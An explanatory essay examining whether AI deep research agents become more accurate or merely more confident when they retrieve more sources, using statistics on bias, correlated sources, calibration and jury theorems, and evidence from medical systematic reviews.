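# Does broader retrieval make AI-generated research more reliable or only more confident?

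## How AI research tools find sources, and what reliable and confident mean

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans an investigation, repeatedly searches the web or a document collection, reads part of what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one. These tools extend retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, meaning documents that a search finds and passes to the model, as well as from what it learned in training. A simple RAG system retrieves once and then answers, while a deep research agent retrieves many times. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, describes the various designs as converging on a single loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize.

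OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), promised an agent that would draw on hundreds of online sources. It also warned that the tool might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumors and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Whether broader retrieval makes AI-generated research more reliable or only more confident can depend on how we define "broader", "reliable" and "confident", since each has several meanings.

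### From a question to a cited report

Suppose someone asks such a tool whether a daily vitamin D supplement prevents colds. The agent first plans its research by breaking the question into smaller ones, such as which trials exist, what doses they used, who took part and what health agencies advise. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that users can review and change this plan before the research starts, and Google's documentation page *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a similar option. An omission from the plan is hard to repair later. If the plan doesn't cover people who already get enough vitamin D, the agent may never look for the trials that enrolled them.

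The agent then searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's options to three actions: run a web search, fetch a page, or stop. A search sends a short query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The query can miss a good source. For example, a trial report may use "cholecalciferol" and "acute respiratory infection" where the query has "vitamin D" and "colds", and some agents keep sending nearly the same query after getting poor results. A good source can also rank too low to be retrieved. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) set up their test systems to retrieve the top ten results for each query. Those systems would miss a sound trial ranked fourteenth unless another query brought it into the top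 ten.

The agent next chooses which results to open. Some pages fail to load because the link is dead or the site blocks automated visitors. Sometimes the agent relies on the snippets without opening the pages, which Yu and colleagues call surface-level skimming. A snippet about our vitamin D trial might say "fewer infections" but leave out the next sentence, which limits the finding to people with a deficiency. Even when the agent opens the full page, it can retrieve the decisive passage and then fail to use it.

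By now the agent has collected a mixture of passages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, sort retrieved passages into four groups: those that support the correct answer, those that support a wrong answer, those on the topic that do not contain the answer, and those unrelated to the question. A passage in the third group, such as an article on vitamin D and bone strength, is a distractor. A supplement shop's page claiming that vitamin D stops every cold supports a wrong answer, which makes it more dangerous than a distractor. The basic loop of searching and fetching does not test whether a page is right. According to Zhu and colleagues, such material reaches the report when the agent selects a page that looks credible, compresses it into its working notes, and later reuses the note without checking it. By then the signs that might have put a human reader off, such as the shop's order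 button, have probably gone, and only the claim is left.

Note-taking can also introduce errors. Many systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined open-source systems in which a "searcher" condenses web pages, a "researcher" writes cited notes from the condensed versions, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. They compare the process to a game of telephone. "Participants with low vitamin D had fewer colds" can turn into "vitamin D reduced colds", and the orchestrator, which works from the note, has no access to the original sentence. Citations can also get lost, since a note may merge two pages and cite only one of them, or have no citation at all.

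*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which the orchestrator stops the search and calls a writer agent once it determines that it has enough information or reaches a limit on computing resources. If the search stops too early, it misses sources. Even when the sources are good, the writing stage can produce a flawed report. Yu and colleagues list reports that rely on whichever source appeared early or prominently and omit those that disagree with it, and reports that fill gaps from the model's training. For example, if the outline calls for a section on children, the writer agent may produce one even if the search found nothing on the subject.

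### Three senses of breadth

A tool can be broad in the size of its corpus (the collection of documents it can search), the number of documents it reads, or the number of searches it makes. These can vary independently. Liu and colleagues, for example, used a very large corpus, Wikipedia, but gave the language model only three passages for each question in their main test.

The same separation appears in commercial tools. Google estimates that its standard agent might make about 80 searches on a typical task and take in about 250,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. For its larger version, it estimates up to 160 searches and about 900,000 tokens, which is up to twice as many searches but more than three times as much text. The token count is only a rough guide to reading, since half or more of it is text that the system has already processed once. Both versions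 search the public web by default, so the corpus need not change. OpenAI lets users limit a task to websites of their choice, or give those sites more weight while the rest of the web stays open. The limit shrinks the corpus, perhaps drastically, but the agent may still make as many searches and read as many pages as before.

An experiment on one of these quantities is weak evidence about the other two, because each affects the report differently. In a larger corpus, more documents compete for the same few top results, and those that reach the top may be better or worse than the ones they replace. Reading more documents per search means going further down the ranking, where distractors are likely to be more common. Making more searches can uncover an aspect of the question that the first query missed, or return the same pages again. If a model does worse with twenty passages than with five,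 that is therefore no evidence that it would do worse with a larger corpus.

### Accuracy, citation support and recall

Accuracy is the share of answers or claims that are true. If a report on vitamin D makes ten factual claims and eight are true, its accuracy is 80%. Citation support is the share of cited claims that the cited page supports, whether or not they are true. If all ten claims have citations and the cited pages support seven, citation support is 70%. Some of those seven claims may be false, because a cited page can be wrong.

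| Claim in the report | What the cited page contains | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon contains vitamin D. | A nutrition table listing vitamin D in salmon | Yes | Yes |
| Salmon contains vitamin D. | A salmon recipe with no mention of vitamins | Yes | No |
| Oranges are naturally rich in vitamin D. | A shop's page making the same claim | No | Yes |
| Oranges are naturally rich in vitamin D. | A nutrition table listing almost none in oranges | No | No |

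Someone who clicks the citation to the shop's page will find the claim there, but the claim is still false. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out more generally that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the cited document contains false information. Evaluators often set this problem aside deliberately. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tells raters to ignore whether a source is correct or trustworthy and leaves that to a separate task. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, gives separate verdicts on the citation, using only the cited material, and on the fact, using all the available evidence.

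A source can also support only part of a claim. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on automatic citation checking, gives the example of a claim that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, when the source reports 500 volunteers from 8. Only the number of participants matches, so the source does not support the claim as it stands.

Wallat and colleagues add a further condition, faithfulness, which requires that the cited document actually influenced the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this from memory and then cite any retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct even though the page had no influence on the statement. This matters for arguments about breadth because the number of citations in a report may be a poor guide to how many documents shaped it.

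Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. If twenty trials have tested vitamin D against colds and the agent finds twelve, recall is 60%. Recall is also distinct from accuracy, since the agent could find all twenty trials and misread them, or find only the best three and get the answer right. On the open web nobody knows the true total, which makes recall difficult to measure. Researchers put a great deal of work into raising it in systematic reviews, which search for and select studies by rules fixed in advance. Even perfect recall covers only the documents that exist, and publication bias, the tendency for studies to be published or not depending on their results, can skew the whole set. Hirsch and colleagues, like others who evaluate these tools, use "citation recall" to mean the share of claims that their sources support, which is the same as citation support.

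### Calibration, wording and trust

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions each made with 0.8 confidence, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the system is overconfident.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

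$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose a system gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall into one bin, so its weight is 10/10. Accuracy is 0.6, confidence is 0.9, and the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the system then gives ten more answers at 50% confidence and five are right, those answers form a second bin with no gap. Each bin now has half the weight, so the ECE falls to 0.15.

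ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a system that gave ten answers at 60% confidence and got nine right would also score 0.3, even though it was underconfident. A low ECE also does not mean that a system is accurate or that its confidence scores are useful. A system that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not help identify the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the probability that a correct answer received a higher confidence score than an incorrect one.

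Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a way to mark the answer right or wrong. The score can come from the probabilities a model computes internally, as in the work of Guo and colleagues, or from asking the model to write down a percentage, which researchers call verbal confidence. Long reports seldom meet either requirement. They make many claims, usually without percentages, on questions that may have no agreed answer. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) says that ordinary calibration methods are largely infeasible for such reports because there are no definitive reference answers. Evidence on calibration therefore comes mostly from short factual questions, and applying it to a twenty-page report requires further inference.

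In a finished report, confidence shows in the wording. "Vitamin D prevents colds" expresses much more certainty than "one trial found fewer colds among people with a deficiency", though neither gives a probability. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a claim smoothed when it is a conclusion from combined evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. If two other trials found no difference, "vitamin D prevents colds" is a smoothed claim. A smoothed claim can still be true, so smoothing is not the same as error. It is also not quite the same as overconfidence in the statistical sense, because the claim is compared with the cited documents rather than with the facts.

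A reader's trust is a separate matter, which researchers have to measure by asking or observing people. A report can gain trust even if its existing wording stays the same, for example by growing longer or adding citations. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that fluency, clear organization and dense citation make reports seem authoritative. If they are right, a tool that reads and cites more sources could gain more trust even if none of its claims had improved.

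### Why both answers can be true

Imagine a tool that answers 100 questions after a narrow search. It gets 60 right, and its average stated confidence is 65%. After a broader search, it gets 75 right, and its average confidence is 95%. These numbers are invented, but such a result is possible. The broader search reduces the wrong answers from 40 to 25, but it also raises the tool's overconfidence, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 5 percentage points to 20. The tool now states its remaining wrong answers with high confidence.

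Which version is better depends on the user. Someone who accepts every answer benefits from fewer errors, but someone who uses the stated confidence to decide what to check may be worse off, because the wrong answers no longer stand out. The tool would be "only more confident" if its confidence had risen to 95% while the number of correct answers stayed at 60. Researchers would need to measure both accuracy and confidence to identify that outcome, because accuracy alone would look the same if the search had changed nothing, and confidence alone would look the same if the answers had improved.

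## What more sources can and cannot fix in principle

Suppose an agent finds several trials of whether vitamin D prevents colds and averages their results. Chance differences in who enrolls and who catches a cold push some results up and others down. A shared bias pushes them all the same way, as can happen when trials that found no effect go unpublished. Averaging over more trials cancels more of the chance error but doesn't remove the shared bias.

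### Bias, variance and the number of sources

Let θ be the true effect, *b* the bias that all the sources share, and *e<sub>i</sub>* the chance error of source *i*, which is zero on average and has variance σ². Source *i* then gives the value θ + *b* + *e<sub>i</sub>*, and the average of *n* sources misses the truth by *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the chance errors. The mean squared error is the expected square of that miss:

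$$E\left[(b+\bar e)^2\right] = b^2 + 2b\,E[\bar e] + E[\bar e^2] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The middle term vanishes because the chance errors are zero on average. The last term becomes σ²/*n* because averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. More sources therefore shrink σ²/*n* toward zero but leave *b*² unchanged.

Suppose the true effect is 0.20, where zero means no effect, but the sources average 0.35, a bias of 0.15. Each source has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.20. The table shows the typical error of the average (the square root of the mean squared error) and the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Without bias, such intervals would contain the true effect 95% of the time.

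| Sources | Typical error | 95% interval around 0.35 | How often such intervals contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 68% |
| 25 | 0.155 | 0.27 to 0.43 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.151 | 0.31 to 0.39 | Almost never |

Going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the typical error by only about a sixth, but the interval becomes five times narrower and no longer contains the true value of 0.20. Someone who read the interval as a measure of reliability would greatly overestimate how much the answer had improved.

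Ten sources with the same standard error but a bias of only 0.03 have a typical error of 0.07, less than half that of the hundred more biased sources. Their interval, about 0.11 to 0.35, contains the true value. Even two such sources, with a typical error of 0.145, would be more accurate than any number of the more biased ones, whose typical error never falls below 0.15.

A language model does not literally average its sources, so the formula is only a benchmark for what pooling can achieve. Of the three senses of breadth, the number of documents read is closest to *n*. Using a larger corpus or new queries changes which documents the model reads, so it can change *b*, for better or worse.

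Statisticians met the same problem in very large surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that when a dataset holds *n* members of a population of *N*, the gap between its average and the population's average is exactly

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

where σ is the spread of the values in the population and ρ is the correlation between a member's value and whether that member got into the dataset. From polling on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. That is a tiny correlation. But if 1% of eligible voters answer, about 2.3 million people, (*N* − *n*)/*n* is 99, and the squared error is 0.005² × 99, or about 1/400, times σ². A genuinely random sample of about 400 people would do as well. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox: "the more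 the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

The false certainty comes from the error bars. According to a comment quoted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the problem is that they are computed from sampling error alone instead of total error. With a hundred sources in the vitamin D example, an interval that allowed for a bias of up to 0.15 in either direction would run from about 0.16 to 0.54. It would contain the truth but be almost as wide as the ordinary interval from four sources. Calculating it would also require some idea of the size of the bias, which cannot be estimated from the sources if they all share it.

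### The effective number of sources

Sources can also share part of their error without all sharing the same fixed bias. Two trials may use the same unreliable test for colds, and two articles may rely on the same trial. If the errors of every pair of sources have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. Setting this equal to σ²/*m*, the variance from *m* independent sources, and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

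$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.2, ten sources are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to about 4.6. As *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/*r*, which is 5 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analyzed this case in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low".

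Human experts often agree closely enough to make this a practical concern. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects correlations between experts' judgments that range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. It also describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as closely correlated as their forecasts, the thirteen people would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. That is a big assumption, because forecasts can also agree because they are right.

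In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight language models 529 numerical estimation questions and collected about 350 answers per question from each model. They split the mean squared error into three parts: the square of a model's overall bias, the variance of the error shared by all its answers to a question, and the remaining variance divided by the number of answers. Only the last part shrinks with more answers. For the median model, the shared error made up 90.6% of the variance, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut it by 74% to 79%.

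Different models shared less error than repeated answers from one model, but at the typical correlation between models, 0.59, thirty answers would still be equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the members of a team read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. These were fairly small models answering from memory, so the figures do not transfer to retrieved documents, whose errors may be much less correlated.

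### Ten copies of one press release

The extreme case is a correlation of 1, which is common on the web, as when ten outlets print the same press release. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on the release's claim, and the release is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3, so after one article they are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A reader who mistakenly treats all ten articles as independent multiplies by 3 ten times and gets odds of 59,049 to 1, a probability of 99.998%.

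The odds should still be 3 to 1. Outlets that print whatever arrives would print the release whether the claim was true or false, so the nine further articles don't change the odds. A copy adds evidence only if the outlet checked the claim and would have dropped it had the check failed.

Language models seem to make this mistake at least sometimes. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. The documents came without web addresses or dates, so the models could detect the repetition only from the text.

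Findings conflict on how much word-for-word copies of a source influence models. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models heavily discount exact repetitions. But *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which repeating one source verbatim swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources. The results on paraphrase probably matter more for web research, because news outlets tend to rewrite press releases before publishing them.

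### Majority votes and the jury theorem

Many questions call for a verdict instead of a number, such as whether vitamin D prevents colds at all. The counterpart of averaging is then a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet studied such votes in 1785. In the modern form of Condorcet's jury theorem, an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability *p* greater than 1/2, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right is

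$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises with *n* and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the result flips, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Voters can violate the independence condition without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes such as shared evidence, concepts and methods are enough to correlate their votes. Web pages that all rely on the same three trials are therefore not independent, even if their writers never met. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) includes the case in which every voter follows one common signal, and the majority is then right with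 probability *p* however many people vote.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model of partial copying, published by Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a 70% chance of being right when judging alone. If followers copy 20% of the time and the leader is wrong, each follower is still right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so a very large crowd will outvote the leader. If they copy 40% of the time, that probability drops to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the crowd is wrong whenever the leader is. Its accuracy is then 70%, no better than one person's. The crowd stops correcting the leader's mistakes once followers copy more than about 29% of the time.

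Larger groups can still be more accurate than smaller ones when their members are not independent. *More, better or different?* (2024), which reviews variants of Condorcet's jury theorem, includes one that Ladha proved in 1992 for jurors who are not independent. But *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that when every pair of language models in a group has the same error correlation, adding models can lower the group's error rate only to a fixed limit above zero.

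Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and replace it with a weaker one, that voters are independent once we hold fixed their shared influences, including the evidence. That evidence is sometimes misleading, and then most voters are wrong. Suppose the available evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, where each source is right with probability 0.7, and is misleading on the other 20%, where each source is right with probability 0.3. A single source is right 62% of the time overall. A majority of 101 sources is right about 80% of the time, and adding more does not help, because the majority already fails on nearly all the misleading questions and almost no others. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

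In this example, roughly 70 of the 101 sources agree on every question, whether the evidence is sound or misleading, so the size of the majority does not show which it is. Someone who applied Condorcet's original theorem would be almost certain each time but wrong one time in five. Unanimity can also mislead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In simulations, they were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions with a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

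The theorem also requires equally competent voters. If one source is right 90% of the time and we add two that are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, even when all three are independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar loss in practice. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, since the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal skill may also have contributed. Correlated errors and unequal skill are both reasons to weigh sources instead of counting them. Meng similarly recommends giving small, high-quality survey datasets far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with others.

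### Does varied evidence confirm more than repeated evidence?

If shared errors are the problem, varying the sources seems like the solution. The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly. Philosophers long regarded this as almost a truism, but in 2002 Bovens and Hartmann built a Bayesian model in which it sometimes fails: two positive reports from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than two from separate instruments.

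*The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) sets out the model in a simplified form. A reliable instrument always gives the right result, and an unreliable one gives results at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one comes out positive 25% of the time. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of one positive report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If it is false, the chance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Positive reports from two separate instruments therefore multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 2 × 2 = 4. With a single instrument, the chance of two positives is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.25 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05 if it is false, which multiplies the odds by 5. Repeating the same instrument raises the odds more because a random instrument would rarely come out positive twice, so the second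 positive is evidence that the instrument works.

Claveau objected in 2013 that broken instruments more often get stuck on one result than give random ones. If the numbers above stay the same, but an unreliable instrument has a 25% chance of being stuck on positive, two positives from the same instrument raise the odds by a factor of 2, no more than one positive would. Positives from two separate instruments still raise them by a factor of 4. In this version, separate instruments always confirm more than a single one.

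The thesis ran into further trouble when the debate turned to other kinds of variety. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier (2019) distinguish between using sources that would go wrong for different reasons and using sources that test different consequences of the hypothesis. Trials of colds and laboratory studies of immune cells, for example, would test different consequences of the idea that vitamin D fights infection. They found that evidence on different consequences sometimes confirms a hypothesis less than evidence on the same one, even when the sources are probably reliable. This can happen, for example, when a source reports success on every test, although even a true hypothesis would probably fail some of them. The perfect record suggests that the source would report success whether or not the hypothesis was true. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is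 at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

They and Claveau also found that the thesis can fail when independence comes in degrees, but Landes traced Claveau's counterexamples to an inconsistent way of measuring those degrees, and they disappear under a different measure. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* (Osimani and Landes, 2022) found that the thesis also fails with a subtler kind of unreliable source, such as a company-sponsored study that leans toward positive results but still responds to the facts. However, their full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, reports that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased. *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) found more failures when the reasoner uses ranges of probability instead of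 single numbers.

The rule of thumb seems safe enough for web research. The exceptions in which repetition is better involve a source that makes a new observation, but an outlet that reprints a press release has observed nothing. A supplement shop's page is also much more like a stuck instrument than one that gives random readings, since it would recommend vitamin D whatever the trials had found.

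### When a wider search reduces bias

The formula for mean squared error assumes that every source has the same bias, but a wider search can find sources with different biases or none. This is the best argument for breadth. In the first example, 25 biased sources gave a typical error of 0.155. Adding 25 unbiased sources with the same standard error halves the bias of the average to 0.075 and reduces the typical error to 0.080. Adding 25 more sources with the original bias would have reduced it only to 0.153. If the added sources had instead been biased downward by 0.15, the two biases would have canceled out, leaving a typical error of 0.028, but a wider search can't be relied on to find biases that cancel.

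The mixed set gives a much better answer, but it is still overconfident. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.33, which excludes the true value of 0.20, and intervals built this way would contain the true value only about a quarter of the time. The 25 unbiased sources alone would have a typical error of 0.04, half that of the mixed set. Broader retrieval is therefore valuable when nobody knows which sources to trust, though knowing that would help more.

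Breadth also helps when a search comes close to finding everything. In Meng's formula, the square-root term goes to zero as *n* approaches *N*. Suppose twenty trials exist and the agent's search favors positive ones. If it finds eighteen instead of ten, and the correlation between a trial's result and its chance of being found stays the same, the error falls by two-thirds. Any bias that all twenty trials share would remain.

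Finally, a wide search can expose disagreement. In the mixed example, the biased sources cluster around 0.35 and the unbiased ones around 0.20, and the gap between their averages is more than 2.5 times its standard error. A tool that compared the groups would have good reason to report a dispute. If the search had found only the biased group, its 25 sources would have appeared to agree.

In a similar study in medicine, *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) answered real questions from transplant patients using handbooks from several institutions. They found that better retrieval revealed far more disagreement between the handbooks than earlier estimates had suggested. A tool that consulted only one handbook would have given patients a single answer without showing them that other handbooks disagreed. Disagreement does not show which handbook is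 right, but it is a reason to lower the stated confidence.

### Conditions that experiments can test

Adding sources should help most when their errors are largely independent. To test this, researchers could give a tool 5, 10, 20 and then 40 documents on questions with known answers. If most errors are independent, accuracy should keep rising for some time. If accuracy levels off early, the sources may share errors, though the model may also handle longer input poorly. Repeating the test with unrelated filler in place of the extra documents would help separate these explanations.

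The added sources should also be wrong for different reasons than the existing ones. To test whether this matters, researchers could compare twenty pages from supplement sellers with twenty drawn from a mixture of sellers' pages, independent trials and health agencies' reviews. Because the number of documents is the same, any gain would have to come from the choice of sources. The mixture could still do worse if the new sources were much less accurate than the old ones and the tool gave them equal weight, so the experiment should include some inaccurate sources.

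A tool must also detect when its sources depend on one another. Nine rewritten copies of an article it has already read should change neither its answer nor its confidence. Its confidence should rise if it finds nine independent studies that agree with the article, and should usually fall if it finds credible studies that contradict it. If the tool counts sources that repeat the same error as independent support, its confidence will rise with each one while its accuracy stays flat.

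## How much wider searching changes the results of systematic reviews

Medical researchers can run a version of these tests on an existing systematic review by removing the studies that a narrower search would have missed, redoing the calculation and comparing the two answers. In most reviews the answer hardly changes. But reviewers also follow strict rules when assessing everything they find, so the result may not apply to an AI tool that searches widely and selects loosely.

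### What Cochrane requires of a search

Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of health care, sets standards for searches in *Searching for studies*. Reviewers must search CENTRAL, Cochrane's register of controlled trials, and the two main databases of medical research, MEDLINE and (if they have access) Embase. They must also check trial registers, which include trials that may never reach a journal, and the reference lists of the studies they include. Several further steps are "highly desirable", such as searching specialist and regional databases, looking for theses and conference abstracts, and asking researchers about unpublished work. Cochrane justifies nearly all of these steps by saying that searches should be as extensive as possible, to reduce the risk of publication bias and to find as much relevant evidence as possible.

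The standards also cover the wording of a search. For vitamin D and colds, a reviewer would typically write one group of terms for colds, one for vitamin D and one for randomized trials. A record must match at least one term in every group, so a trial report that uses "cholecalciferol" instead of "vitamin D" still qualifies. The reviewer also adds the subject headings each database assigns to its articles, which can catch a trial whose authors chose an unexpected word. An agent that sends one short query to a web search engine has neither safeguard. Reviewers must also justify any limit on publication date, record each search in enough detail for others to repeat it, and rerun searches that are more than a year old by the time of publication.

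One of the riskier ways to widen a search is to follow citations forward, from a known trial to later papers that cite it. Cochrane (2024), in a technical supplement to its handbook, recommends this only as an addition to other methods, because researchers may selectively cite studies with positive results. An AI agent that searched this way could read more documents and end up with a more biased set.

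Systematic reviewers have no agreed standard for when a search is wide enough. *Defining the process to literature searching in systematic reviews* (Cooper, Booth and colleagues, 2018) compared nine guides from Cochrane and other bodies. Eight called for thorough searches to limit bias, but the guides did not agree on how many databases to search, and only one discussed when to stop.

### Broad search, strict selection

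Before searching, reviewers write down which studies will qualify. For the vitamin D question, they might accept only randomized trials that compared vitamin D with a placebo and counted colds. These rules would exclude a supplement shop's page because it does not report a trial. Setting the rules in advance makes it harder to change them later to favor a preferred result. Two people then screen the search results independently, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text of those that remain, and settle any disagreements.

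Reviewers next judge each qualifying study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design could have distorted its result. They check, for example, whether the staff who enrolled patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. Staff who knew might have steered healthier patients toward the new treatment. A trial with this weakness may stay in the review, but it makes reviewers less confident in the conclusion.

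Finally, reviewers rate how certain the evidence is. Cochrane uses GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have a high risk of bias, if their results conflict, if the estimate is imprecise, if the trials addressed a somewhat different question from the review's, or if there are signs of publication bias. Twenty flawed trials can therefore produce a narrow interval and still receive a low rating. GRADE stops the stated confidence from rising automatically with the number of sources, as it did in the earlier example of the hundred biased sources.

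Systematic reviewers reject nearly all the records they retrieve. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* (Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues, 2017) studied 58 reviews from a medical center in Rotterdam. Searches of four databases returned 125,257 records after duplicates were removed, and the reviews included 1,716 of them. That is about 2,160 records per review, of which reviewers kept about 30. A deep research agent that ran 80 searches and looked at ten results from each would see at most 800 records, and it would have no fixed rule for rejecting any of them unless its designers or users had supplied one.

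### Dropping databases from finished reviews

The most direct evidence on the number of databases comes from *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* (Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues, 2016). The study used 129 Cochrane reviews relevant to child health (57 on acute respiratory infections, 38 on infectious diseases, and 34 on developmental, psychosocial and learning problems). For each review, the researchers picked one meta-analysis, usually the review's designated primary analysis, and searched ten databases for each of its trials. They then recalculated the result using only the trials in MEDLINE, and again using those in MEDLINE plus each of the other databases in turn.

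On average, MEDLINE contained 85% of the trials in a respiratory meta-analysis, 92% in an infectious disease one and 75% in a developmental one. The median was 100% in all three groups, so searching MEDLINE alone would have lost no trials in at least half of the meta-analyses in each. Because MEDLINE had more gaps in the developmental group, Hartling and colleagues used it together with PsycINFO, a psychology database, as the starting point for that group.

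Statistical significance rarely changed. Among 55 respiratory meta-analyses, it changed in 6 with MEDLINE alone and in 2 when Embase was added. Among 37 on infectious diseases, it changed in 2 with MEDLINE alone and in 1 when BIOSIS, a life sciences database, was added. In the developmental group, it changed in 1 of 33 with MEDLINE and PsycINFO together. In total, significance changed in 4 of 125 meta-analyses with the best pair of databases for each field.

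The estimates changed more often, though usually not by much. With MEDLINE and Embase, 12 of the 57 respiratory estimates changed, 7 of them by less than 20%. With MEDLINE and PsycINFO, 15 of the 33 developmental estimates changed, 13 of them by less than 20%. The largest losses tended to be in small reviews on unusual topics. Two reviews of influenza treatments, one on a homeopathic remedy and one on Chinese herbs, had only two trials each, and MEDLINE and BIOSIS contained none of them.

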